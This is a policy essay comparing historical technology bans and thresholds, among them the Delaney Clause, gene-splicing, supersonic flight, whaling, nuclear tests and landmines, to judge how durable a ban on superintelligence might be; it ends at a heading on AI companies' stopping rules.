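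Williams agreed that the risks were trivial. A person would run a one-in-a-million risk by eating one peanut every 250 days, if it contained the permitted level of a natural toxin. He also saw that the ban could make people less safe, because a manufacturer who could not use a carcinogenic dye with a risk of one in 20 million might switch to one that was toxic in some other way and twice as dangerous. He still ruled against the FDA, "with some reluctance", because the law required the agency to refuse approval once tests had found that a dye caused cancer, although it let the agency weigh many factors for every other hazard. Witnesses in 1960 had asked for almost exactly the exception the FDA now wanted, and a House committee had turned them down.

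The case for the strict rule was stronger than the peanut comparison suggests. If all of the roughly 240 million Americans then alive had used an additive with a one-in-a-million risk, it would have caused cancer in about 240 of them, and the FDA meant to apply its exception to one additive after another.

In January 1988, a cosmetics trade association asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The government had lost in the lower court, but the Justice Department's brief, *Cosmetic, Toiletry and Fragrance Association v. Public Citizen*, opposed review, and the justices declined.

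### How Congress replaced the clause for pesticides

Pesticides involved far more money than dyes. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to apply the Delaney Clause to pesticide residues in processed food, but a different section of the law let it weigh risks against benefits for raw crops. A farmer could therefore be allowed to spray a chemical on tomatoes for salad but not on tomatoes for ketchup. The National Academies' *The Current System Theory and Practice*, part of a 1987 study, traced the problem to these two rules, the EPA's own practices, and growing information on how toxic and widespread pesticides were.

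In 1988 the EPA adopted an exception for negligible risks. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the agency had found that four pesticides it had approved were carcinogens, but it refused to withdraw them because it considered the danger tiny. Several individuals sued, joined by the Natural Resources Defense Council, Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO union federation. The federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled that the clause allowed no such exception, and the Supreme Court let the ruling stand in 1993. The Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices* reported that, according to EPA officials, at least 32 pesticides were carcinogens at some level and might have to be withdrawn.

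The EPA was slow to carry out the ruling. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the agency had proposed to revoke the approvals at issue for processed food but had not revoked the matching approvals for raw crops, even though its own policy required it to. Food processors and growers petitioned the EPA to drop that policy, and the agency asked for public comment on the petition. By 1993, Congress and the Clinton administration were debating whether to replace the zero-risk standard with "negligible risk", according to the federal advisory body ACUS (1993).

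Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act in July 1996 without a vote against it. The act exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and required a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from a person's total exposure. The new standard resembled the one the FDA had long applied to ordinary additives, which *Regulation* had pointed out never meant zero risk. Manufacturers kept products that the court's ruling would have removed. Environmental groups got a single health standard for raw and processed food, and an extra tenfold margin of safety for children unless reliable data supported a different one. *Dangerous Compromises of the FQPA*, a law review article, cites a report that "both sides won" but argues that the act's requirements could perversely increase harm to public health.

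For many pesticides, the threshold was stricter than the ban had been. The Delaney Clause covered only cancer, not damage to the nervous system, which was the main worry with several common insecticides. The EPA had to review more than 9,700 existing residue limits within ten years. By August 2006 it had confirmed about 5,200 of them, recommended changing 1,200 and recommended revoking 3,200, although some of the revocations were for uses that manufacturers had already abandoned.

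The 1960 clause still applies to food colours. In 1990 the FDA barred the dye Red No. 3 from cosmetics because high doses had caused thyroid tumours in male rats, but left it in food. Consumer groups petitioned in 2022, and in January 2025 the agency revoked its approval for food and medicines taken by mouth, giving food companies two years to comply. The FDA said the dye caused cancer in rats in a way that does not occur in people. Under a threshold based on human risk, Red No. 3 would probably have stayed on sale. But the clause was less durable than its unchanged text suggests, because the FDA went 35 years without applying it to this dye in food despite having the evidence to do so.

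### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One might have given bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The pause was to last "until the potential hazards of such recombinant DNA molecules have been better evaluated" or until researchers had found ways to stop the molecules from spreading.

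This ban was meant to end once a condition was met, though nobody could enforce it. Western laboratories appear to have respected it, but Soviet scientists continued such work while their government was setting up a secret biological weapons programme.

The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 roughly 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and decided that most of the experiments could go ahead if researchers matched their precautions to the estimated risk. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. The group still wanted to put off the most dangerous experiments. It had no new proof that the rest were safe, so the change at Asilomar was mainly in the second half of the condition, the methods of containment.

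The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines in June 1976 that bound the scientists it funded but not private companies. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed facility like those used for the deadliest viruses. They also kept outright bans on cloning genes for potent toxins and on releasing the new organisms into the environment. Scientists needed special permission to grow more than ten litres of the organisms.

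Later evidence suggested that the risks were smaller than feared. In 1977 specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that K-12, the weakened strain of *E. coli* used in most of the experiments, was very unlikely to cause epidemics. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues then tested the risk directly in a P4 laboratory. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12 bacteria and exposed mice to them. In 1979 they reported that the bacteria were far less infectious to the animals than the virus itself. The NIH loosened its rules that year and again in 1980, and in 1982 it replaced the remaining bans with case-by-case approval. Its advisory committee, however, refused to make the guidelines voluntary.

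Demand for gene-splicing grew over the same years. Genentech, founded in 1976, used the technique to make human insulin in 1978, and its partner Eli Lilly needed tanks much larger than ten litres to manufacture it. University biologists lobbied against bills that would have turned the guidelines into law, and Congress passed none of them. The historian Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), argues that commercial and professional interests drove much of the relaxation, and that policymakers stretched evidence about one weakened strain, K-12, to cover other work. Her criticism is weakest for K-12, because scientists had tested for the feared outcome and it mostly had not occurred. The routine gene-splicing that the 1974 letter interrupted has since caused no known epidemic.

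### Supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a cone of shock waves, which people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested whether people would get used to the booms by sending jets over Oklahoma City to make eight a day for six months. According to Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?*, the share of residents who said they could live with the booms fell from 91% to 73%, and people filed more than 5,000 claims for damage. William Shurcliff, a physicist, founded a campaign against America's planned supersonic airliner, and Congress cut off the airliner's funding in 1971.

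Two years later the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying over the United States at "a true flight Mach number greater than 1" (faster than sound) without special authorisation (Code of Federal Regulations, *Civil aircraft sonic boom*, 2008). The agency was concerned about noise, but it banned speed because it did not know how much noise to allow. *Supersonic Aircraft Operations in the United States*, by the FAA lawyer Petronis (2016), quotes the agency's 1970 admission that neither technology nor psychology had established what level of boom was "tolerable" or "acceptable".

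The Environmental Law Reporter's *FAA Promulgates Strict New Sonic Boom Regulation* (1973) explained that, under the ban, anyone who wanted to fly supersonic had to show that it was environmentally acceptable, and that the FAA would authorise controlled flights so manufacturers could try to show this.

Manufacturers later looked to a technique called Mach cutoff, which lets a jet fly supersonic without its boom reaching the ground. Sound travels at about 760 mph near the ground but about 660 mph in the cold air where jets cruise. A jet flying there at 1.1 times the local speed of sound is moving at about 726 mph, which is supersonic at that altitude but slower than sound near the ground. As its shock waves descend into warmer air, they bend back upwards, and in the right weather they never reach the surface. One company told the FAA that it could fly this way under the existing rule. Petronis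 disagreed, because the rule prohibited supersonic speed as well as booms, and because nobody could yet predict the effect reliably from a moving aircraft. The company would need an exemption or a new rule.

After listening to simulated sonic booms at a NASA laboratory, the economist Eli Dourado (2023) found even the loudest "not that big of a deal" and called the 1973 ban industrial vandalism. Senators had rejected a proposal to lift the ban in 2018, after 38 environmental, health and community groups urged them to, according to Common Dreams (2019).

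The technical evidence improved in February 2025, when the start-up Boom Supersonic used Mach cutoff on an FAA-authorised test flight. In June President Trump ordered the agency to repeal the ban within 180 days and set an interim noise standard. His order, *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight* (Federal Register, 2025), says the ban had weakened American competitiveness and ceded leadership "to foreign adversaries".

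The FAA announced its proposal on 30 June 2026, about seven months late. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) would let an aircraft exceed the speed of sound if its boom raised the air pressure at ground level by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Reason's *Trump's FAA Moves To End the 50-Year Ban on Domestic Supersonic Flight* (2026) puts the figure for Concorde at 1.94, almost 18 times as much. An operator would have to show by measurement or modelling that it could stay within the limit, but would not then need permission for each flight. Reason attributes the limit to Boom Supersonic's research, but the FAA cites a NASA study and measurements of Concorde that the Department of Transportation published in 1980.

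This limit would preserve most of the original ban's protection if it measured how annoying a boom is, but critics doubt that it does. De Vries (2026), in *The FAA's Supersonic Overland Rule Draws Fire Over Its Sonic-Boom Metric*, reports that pressure alone leaves out how suddenly a boom arrives, how long it lasts and which frequencies it contains, all of which affect annoyance. Noise experts convened by the UN's aviation body considered about 70 possible measures in 2014 and set this one aside early. If regulators later switch to a better measure, companies that have already designed aircraft for the old one will have a strong reason to resist.

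The FAA also heard mainly from industry before it wrote the proposal, holding eight listening sessions with manufacturers and trade associations in August 2025. A year later, the Sierra Club and the environmental law group Earthjustice responded that corporate interests, not new science, were behind the repeal. They also object to the fuel that supersonic jets burn, which a noise limit does not address.

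The public comment period ended on 17 August 2026, and ten days later the FAA had not issued a final rule. Regulators were still considering changes to the restrictions at the end of October, according to AVweb's *NASA X-59 Begins Cross-Country Flight to Florida* (2026). NASA was then preparing to measure the noise of its experimental X-59, which should produce a softer boom, before flying it over selected communities to ask residents about the sound. Congress may settle the matter first, because a bill that would require the FAA to allow supersonic flight when no boom reaches the ground passed the House in March and a Senate committee in July, according to the Office of Rep. Troy E. Nehls' *Rep. Troy E. Nehls Applauds U.S. Senate Committee* (2026).

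### Human embryos after 14 days

The Warnock committee's 14-day limit on embryo research became British law in 1990. The act forbids "keeping or using an embryo after the appearance of the primitive streak", and treats the streak as appearing within 14 days of fertilisation. The streak is a line of cells that marks where the body will start to form, and by then an embryo can usually no longer split into twins. The committee knew that people disagreed about the moral status of embryos, and it chose a precise limit partly to reassure the public that research would not go on indefinitely.

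About a dozen countries wrote similar limits into law. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), whose guidelines many universities and journals follow, listed research beyond 14 days as a prohibited activity.

For decades the limit hardly restricted scientists, because they could not keep embryos alive in the laboratory for much more than a week. In 2016, teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University grew human embryos for 12 or 13 days, then stopped to stay within the limit. Researchers wanted to grow embryos for longer because the body's basic plan and the beginnings of its organs appear in the following two weeks. They hoped to learn why many pregnancies fail at that stage and how some birth defects arise.

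In May 2021 the ISSCR removed research past 14 days from its list of prohibited activities and set no new limit. It called for public discussion in each country and said that a specialised review could decide whether a particular project justified going past 14 days, provided the public broadly supported longer research and the law allowed it. The requirement for public support resembles the second condition in the Statement on Superintelligence, and neither defines how much support would be enough.

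Britain, Canada and Australia kept the limit in law. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and Britain's fertility regulator did the same in late 2024, but only legislators can make the change. Some scientists have turned to embryo-like structures grown from stem cells, which fit poorly into laws that count days from fertilisation. The ISSCR responded in 2025 with a new ban on growing these structures to the point where they might be able to survive.

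### Evidence of safety and demand

New evidence was the main reason the rules on recombinant DNA changed. Scientists loosened the original pause before they had much evidence, but the later relaxations came after researchers had tested the dangers people feared. Companies wanted the same changes, so it is hard to say how much the NIH would have loosened its rules without the tests.

Lifting the ban on supersonic flight seems to have required both evidence and demand. American manufacturers had wanted a supersonic business jet since at least 2004, but as late as 2016 the FAA regarded Mach cutoff as unproven. The 2025 test flight gave the agency evidence that a boom can miss the ground in the right weather. Trump then ordered the ban's repeal, although the FAA had not yet worked out what should replace it. The flight did not show what residents will accept from the next generation of aircraft,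 which NASA is still testing.

Demand explains more of what happened to the Delaney Clause than evidence of safety does. Government scientists had put the risk from Orange No. 17 at one in 19 billion, but Congress gave the dye no relief. Red No. 3 lost its approval even though the FDA did not believe it caused cancer in people through the mechanism seen in rats. Congress spared saccharin and the disputed pesticides, although nobody had shown in 1977 that saccharin was harmless and no discovery between 1992 and 1996 showed that the pesticides were safe. Millions of consumers wanted the sweetener, and farmers and food companies depended on the pesticides, while manufacturers could replace a dye much more easily.

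The 14-day limit on embryo research has always rested mainly on a moral objection, not on safety. An experiment can show what researchers might learn in the third week, but not whether they ought to keep an embryo alive that long. The 2016 advance created a demand to change the limit, which now prevented research that had become possible, but it did not answer the moral objection.

How easily someone could change a rule also mattered. The ISSCR revised its own guidelines, and the NIH loosened its rules repeatedly within six years. The 14-day limit survived in national laws even though scientists in those countries had the same new techniques and the same reasons to use them. Courts stopped two American agencies from adding exceptions to the Delaney Clause, leaving the decision to Congress.

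The Delaney Clause is also relevant to the displacement argument because it coexisted for decades with conditional rules. In *Public Citizen v. Young*, the contrast with those rules protected the ban. Because Congress had given the FDA discretion over other hazards, Williams concluded that it had meant to give none over cancer. A similar contrast helped to undo the ban for pesticides. The EPA could approve a chemical on raw tomatoes but had to forbid it in ketchup, which made the ban look irrational and let its opponents present a single threshold as more consistent. A ban on superintelligence alongside licensing for slightly weaker AI would invite the same complaint wherever the boundary separated two systems that seemed equally dangerous.

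The bans on recombinant DNA and supersonic flight still allowed people to gather direct evidence about the banned technology. Scientists could study a dangerous virus in a sealed laboratory, and a manufacturer could fly one aircraft over a test area. A ban on building superintelligence would allow researchers to study only weaker systems, so demand could grow much faster than direct evidence of safety. Congress did not wait for evidence of safety in the cases of saccharin and pesticides.

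## Bans that held, replaced thresholds or ended in other ways

The countries that regulate whaling voted in 1982 to ban commercial hunting, partly because scientists could not say how many whales it was safe to kill. In 1994 they accepted a formula for calculating safe catches, but they have never used it to lift the ban.

### Whaling

Whalers killed an estimated 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century, including nearly 70,000 a year in the 1960s, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC), through which governments regulate whaling, voted 25 to 7 to set every commercial catch limit at zero from the 1985/86 season. Its members also agreed to assess the ban's effects by 1990 and to consider setting other limits, but they did not commit to lifting the ban.

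The International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'* gives two reasons for the vote for a moratorium on whaling. Scientists lacked the data to apply the method then in use, a problem that research could resolve. Governments also disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all, which research could not settle.

The IWC's scientists spent more than eight years on a better method. It needs only two kinds of data, which are the number of whales killed each year and survey estimates of how many are alive. Huseby and Aldrin (2006), in *Updated documentation of a Fortran 77 subroutine implementing the catch limit algorithm*, set out how it works:

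1. A simple model tracks the stock from year to year. If *P* is this year's stock, *C* the catch and *P*<sub>0</sub> the stock before hunting began, next year's stock is *P* − *C* + 1.4184*μP*(1 − (*P*/*P*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>2</sup>). The number *μ* measures how fast the whales reproduce.
2. Nobody knows *μ*, how far the surveys are off, or *D*, the current stock as a share of the original one. The algorithm starts with a range for each and treats every value in it as equally likely. It then shifts towards the values that best fit the surveys, but much more slowly than standard statistics would.
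3. For each combination of values, it calculates a catch. If *D* is 0.54 or less, the catch is zero. Otherwise it is 3*μ*(*D* − 0.54)*P*.
4. This produces a range of possible catches, some more probable than others. The official limit is the 41st percentile, a little below the middle of the range.

Suppose a stock has 10,000 whales, which is 74% of its original size, and *μ* is 0.02. If scientists knew all this for certain, the limit would be 3 × 0.02 × 0.20 × 10,000, or 120 whales.

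Scientists at the International Whaling Commission (IWC) are never certain how depleted a whale stock is, and the IWC's formula sets a lower catch limit when they are less certain. The limit is zero whenever there is at least a 41% chance that the stock is at or below 54% of its original size. Before any survey, the formula puts that chance at 54%, so no hunting is allowed until the stock has been surveyed. Supporters of a conditional ban on superintelligence have not yet written a pass-or-fail test of this kind. The IWC's scientists had an advantage, though, because they could try out candidate formulas on simulated whale populations whose true size they knew.

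### Why the formula never took effect

The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) accepted the formula as the main scientific part of a larger set of rules. Before using it, governments had to agree on inspectors and observers, find a way to keep total catches within the limits, and write all the rules into the IWC's binding regulations. Inspection mattered because false catch figures would make the formula's limits wrong, and the resolution records that the Soviet Union had significantly under-reported its catches. The resolution also stated that nothing in it authorised whaling contrary to the ban.

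Governments then argued for more than a decade about how many boats should carry international observers, whether to keep a DNA register of every whale killed, and who should pay. In 2004 the IWC's chair proposed a package of rules that included a date for the ban to end. Some governments objected to tying the rules to lifting the ban, because they were willing to discuss rules for whaling without agreeing to allow it. The next year Japan proposed rules that would have lifted the ban. The proposal needed a three-quarters majority but lost by 23 votes to 29, with 5 abstentions. By 2007 the IWC had recognised that the talks were deadlocked.

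Whaling is therefore only a partial counterexample to the displacement argument. Governments agreed on a threshold and the ban survived for decades, but the threshold never made any whaling lawful, so no company or licensing office came to depend on it. We can't tell from this case what would have happened if the IWC had allowed hunting of a few abundant stocks.

The International Whaling Commission's (IWC) moratorium on commercial whaling shows what can happen when people think a ban's release condition has been met but the ban stays. In September 2018 Japan proposed setting some catch limits and letting a simple majority change the rules. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the proposal lost by 41 votes to 27. Three months later Japan announced that it was leaving the IWC. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2018) complained that some members refused to take any step towards whaling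 even though science had confirmed that certain stocks were abundant. *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan's Withdrawal from IWC* (2020) blamed an "absolute position of zero tolerance".

Japan has hunted whales commercially in its own waters since July 2019 and no longer hunts them in the Antarctic. It sets its catch limits with the IWC's formula, but on a more lenient setting. Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder (2006) explain that the IWC's scientists could tune the formula so that, in simulations, a typical stock stood at 60%, 66% or 72% of its natural size after a century. The IWC chose 72%, while the Fisheries Agency of Japan uses 60%.

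Other countries had found ways around the commercial whaling ban much earlier. Under the whaling convention, a member that formally objects to a new rule is not bound by it, and Norway, Japan, Peru and the Soviet Union objected in 1982. Japan later withdrew its objection but kept hunting under an exemption for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that its research aims did not justify the number of whales it killed in the Antarctic. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Iceland did so in 2006 after leaving the International Whaling Commission and rejoining with an objection.

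Even so, the ban has kept most of its effect. WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026) reports that Iceland had killed 80 fin whales in 2026 by mid-October, Norway usually catches far fewer than its quota of 1,400, and Japan authorised a catch of up to 412. Falling demand helps explain this. The Japanese ate about 200,000 tons of whale meat a year in the 1960s and now eat roughly 5,000.

The whaling ban may soon be stronger. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) reports that a resolution that could have led to a return to commercial whaling was withdrawn on the last day of the IWC's meeting in Hobart this autumn. Iceland's government plans to introduce a permanent ban in February 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Iceland to propose whaling ban next February, leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026).

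### Mining in Antarctica

Governments agreed on a threshold for mining in Antarctica, then replaced it with a ban. They concluded the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* in June 1988, after six years of negotiation. It would have let companies mine if governments had enough information to judge that the work would not do significant environmental damage. A commission of governments would also have had to agree by consensus to open each area.

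The convention could take effect only if every country with a territorial claim in Antarctica joined. Maritime Professional reports that Australia and France refused to join in 1989, after environmental groups had campaigned for years for a "World Park". Two accidents that year strengthened the campaign. An Argentine supply ship ran aground off the Antarctic Peninsula and leaked fuel, and the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska.

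In October 1991 governments signed *The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, also called the Madrid Protocol. It prohibits "any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research". Its terms for lifting the ban are among the strictest in any treaty:

- Until 2048, all the Consultative Parties, which are the countries with a vote on Antarctic matters, have to agree to any change.
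- From 2048, any of them can call a review conference. The conference can adopt a change by a majority of the protocol's members, if that majority includes three-quarters of the countries that had a vote in 1991.
- The change takes effect only after three-quarters of the current Consultative Parties have ratified it, including every one that had a vote in 1991.
- Nobody may mine until binding rules are in force for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions.
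- If a change has been adopted but has not taken effect within three years, any country may leave with two years' notice.

The Antarctic mining ban stays in force unless governments act to end it, as in the MIRI draft treaty on superintelligence. Tracey's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* corrects the common belief that the ban expires in 2048. The requirement to write binding rules first is useful because it prevents governments from lifting the ban before they have worked out safeguards. The right to leave the Protocol weakens this protection somewhat. A country that wanted to mine could win the vote at a conference, wait for an opponent to block ratification, then leave and be free of the ban by about 2053.

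The ban has faced little pressure so far. Mining under thick ice, far from any port, would be extremely expensive, and companies can get the same minerals elsewhere. The exemption for research could become a weak point, because prospecting and research can look the same from outside. In 2024 a witness told a British parliamentary committee that Russian seismic surveys in the Weddell Sea might be prospecting for oil, while Russia has described them as scientific.

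### Nuclear tests

Governments moved from a threshold to a ban on nuclear testing too, although the ban has never legally taken effect. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. They soon disagreed about whether both were keeping to the limit. Each side estimated the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves, whose strength depends on the surrounding rock. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviets of probable violations, but many seismologists thought it was overestimating the size of the Soviet tests. The two countries ratified the treaty only in 1990, after measuring each other's explosions at the test sites.

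When negotiators began work on a worldwide nuclear test ban in 1994, the nuclear powers wanted exceptions for small tests. The United States proposed a limit equivalent to about four pounds of TNT, Russia wanted about ten tons, and France wanted a few hundred tons. Each limit suited the experiments the country's weapons laboratories hoped to continue. Governments without nuclear weapons objected to all of them.

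Zero was the only limit on the yield of nuclear tests that did not favour a particular laboratory. In August 1995 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, concluded that very small tests would add little to confidence in existing American weapons. France and then the United States endorsed a complete ban that month, and Britain and Russia followed. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion".

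This fits Schelling's view that "none" is easier to agree on than "some". But a total ban was also easier to accept by then because the American laboratories were getting expensive computers and lasers that let them study their weapons without exploding them. A ban on building superintelligence would be harder to accept if developers had no comparable substitute.

A zero limit on nuclear tests also can't be fully verified. The monitoring stations of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can reliably detect an explosion of about a kiloton anywhere in the world, but they could miss one equivalent to a few pounds of TNT. Since 2019, the United States has accused Russia of breaking the zero limit with tiny tests, which Russia denies.

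The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can take effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. Nine of them have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification, including the United States, whose Senate voted against it in 1999, and Russia, which withdrew in 2023. Yet from 1999 to the end of 2025, North Korea was the only country known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion. In October 2025 President Trump ordered American testing to resume, though his energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. By the test of durability used here, the ban did well for a quarter of a century, even though the treaty was never in force.

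### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. It is an outright ban because no safeguards can make a biological weapon legal. The treaty has been in force since 1975, although the Soviet Union violated it from the start.

The Soviet government nevertheless built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that claimed to be making medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments understood the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's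 existence in 1992.

The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The same equipment can produce a vaccine or a weapon, so even a visitor might not have known what a laboratory was for. Some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating as well, and the convention gave them no way to check. Negotiators tried to add inspections in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the resulting draft in 2001.

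The Biological Weapons Convention did not stop the Soviet programme, even though the treaty was clear enough for everyone to know that the programme was illegal. Supporters of an outright ban on superintelligence often emphasise how clear it would be, but the Soviet example shows that a clear ban can still be broken.

### Landmines

Five countries openly abandoned the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which forbids armies to use, make, store or transfer mines that explode when a person steps on them. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

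All five states that withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Lithuania's Ministry of National Defence argued that the threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown and that their armies should be free to choose their means of defence. Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start making mines again, and a Lithuanian deputy minister told Reuters that the country would order tens of thousands of them (LRT, 2025). Human Rights Watch objected in *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) that the withdrawals needlessly put civilians at risk.

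The five governments left the ban because they were afraid of Russia, which, like China and the United States, had never joined it. They did not negotiate new conditions to replace the ban. They remain bound by an older agreement, revised in 1996, that allows such mines if armies fence and mark the minefields or use mines that disable themselves. That threshold had existed alongside the ban from the beginning, and it did not prompt the governments to leave by making mines more acceptable.

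The treaty's exit terms also encouraged them to leave early. A country can withdraw with six months' notice, but not while it is fighting a war. Ukraine, already at war, tried to "suspend" the treaty in July 2025, and the other members ruled that it could not. A government that expects to want mines in a future war therefore has to leave while it is at peace.

Three of the five had joined between 2003 and 2005, and Finland and Poland joined in 2012. Few people expected a large war in Europe at either time, and the ban held in these countries for as long as keeping it required little sacrifice.

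### Two broader comparisons

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, compared attempts to restrict weapons over many centuries. He found that total bans tend to outlast partial ones. Success depended on how clear the ban was, how horrible people found the weapon, how useful it was in war, and how many countries had to cooperate.

Much of his evidence comes from the Second World War. While the armies in Europe kept to Schelling's "no gas" rule, governments abandoned partial limits on submarines and bombing. Under a 1930s agreement, a submarine could sink a merchant ship only after its crew and passengers were safe. Submarines that surfaced to do this were easy targets, and within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor the US Navy ordered its submarines to ignore the rule. Air forces were supposed to bomb military targets and spare cities.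 In August 1940 German aircraft bombed London, apparently by mistake. Britain then bombed Berlin, and Germany began a deliberate campaign against British cities.

Scharre's comparison supports the prohibitionists, but it does not isolate the effect of a total ban. Governments are more likely to accept a total ban on a weapon they can do without. Submarines and bombers were far more useful than gas, which troops with masks could survive, so total bans on them might have collapsed just as the partial limits did. Both sides also kept gas in reserve, and fear of retaliation probably helped prevent its use.

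AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* looks at technologies that people held back despite large potential benefits. The research group's Jeffrey Heninger studied three: geoengineering to cool the planet, nuclear power, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Geoengineering might be worth $1–10 trillion a year for a cost of $1–10 billion, yet climate scientists and activists have prevented most research into it. Deliberate-infection trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until several vaccines had been approved.

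Italy's ban on nuclear power is the only outright national ban among these examples. In the United States, according to AI Impacts, safety rules alone raised the cost of building a nuclear plant about tenfold. A strict threshold can therefore hold back a technology almost as much as a ban. AI Impacts suggests this happens because the public blames regulators who approve something dangerous but rarely blames those who refuse something useful. This weakens the claim that officials who run a threshold will gradually relax it, although politicians can still overrule them. In May 2025 Trump ordered the US nuclear regulator to rewrite its rules and decide on new reactors within 18 months.

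In AI Impacts' view, the strongest reason for doubt is that no one in particular could capture most of the benefits. For example, a company that cooled the planet could not charge everyone who benefited. AI companies can charge for what they build, so the pressure on a ban would probably be greater than in any of the three cases.

### Nine cases compared

The table combines these five bans with the four in the previous section. "Demand" includes demand from armies and scientists as well as customers. The ratings are rough judgements.

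| Ban | Could outsiders see a breach? | Demand | Substitutes | Who could lift it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial whaling | Mostly, though Soviet fleets hid catches | Low and falling | Many | Three-quarters of IWC votes; members can object or leave | Mostly held |
| Antarctic mining | Yes, but not prospecting | Low so far | Mines elsewhere | All voting countries until 2048 | Held |
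| Nuclear tests | Yes, except very small ones | Military, moderate | Simulations | Each government, as the treaty is not in force | Mostly held |
| Biological weapons | Rarely | Military, high in the Soviet Union | Other weapons | Each government, by leaving | Broken in secret |
| Landmines | Yes, once armies lay them | Military, rising since 2022 | Partial | Each government, by leaving | Five countries left |
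| Cancer-causing additives | Yes, with good tests | High for pesticides and saccharin, low for dyes | Many for dyes, few for saccharin | Congress | Threshold for pesticides; ban remains for dyes |
| Recombinant DNA | Rarely | High and rising | Few | Scientists, then the NIH | Replaced by conditions |
| Supersonic flight over land | Yes, people hear it | Moderate | Slower aircraft | The FAA or Congress | Repeal proposed |
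| Embryos after 14 days | Rarely | Scientific, rising | Partial | Legislatures; the ISSCR for its guidelines | Guidelines loosened; several laws remain |

Bans have lasted where demand was low and substitutes were good. The three with the best records all forbid something that most governments and companies could do without. When demand rose sharply, as it did for gene-splicing and landmines, people either replaced the ban with conditions or withdrew from it.

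The visibility of breaches seems to matter less than one might expect. Everyone can hear a sonic boom, yet the FAA is still trying to end the ban on supersonic flight. Easy detection prevents secret cheating like the Soviet Union's, but it doesn't stop people from changing the rule openly. Strict amendment rules did help, because a slim majority of IWC members could not have lifted the whaling ban. But such rules help less if each country can leave on its own.

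A ban on superintelligence would have an unfavourable mix of these features. Demand is high, a secret project might be hard to see, and it is unclear how well ordinary AI could replace it.

Nine cases are far too few to establish this pattern as a general rule. Even if each of the four features could only be high or low, there would be 16 possible combinations, and most would be missing from the table. Demand and substitutes also tend to vary together, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered. Knowing that a ban survived makes it easy to judge that demand was low.

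The way the nine cases were chosen is a bigger problem than how few there are. If they were a random sample of technology bans and three had held, the true share that hold could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 70%. But the four in the previous section were chosen because people replaced those bans with conditions or tried to, and the five here because they ended differently. Adding the phase-out of CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, would raise the share that held. So would adding the ban on lawn darts, which is easy to miss because historians rarely write about bans that nobody fights. AI Impacts chose its cases because people had held back from a technology, so those cases can't show how often people do.

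One counterexample is enough to disprove a sweeping claim, even if it comes from a hand-picked sample. The whaling ban shows that governments can agree on a threshold and keep the ban in place, and the Soviet weapons programme shows that an outright ban can fail without a threshold causing the failure. We cannot use the sample to estimate how likely either outcome is for AI.

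## What AI companies did with their own stopping rules

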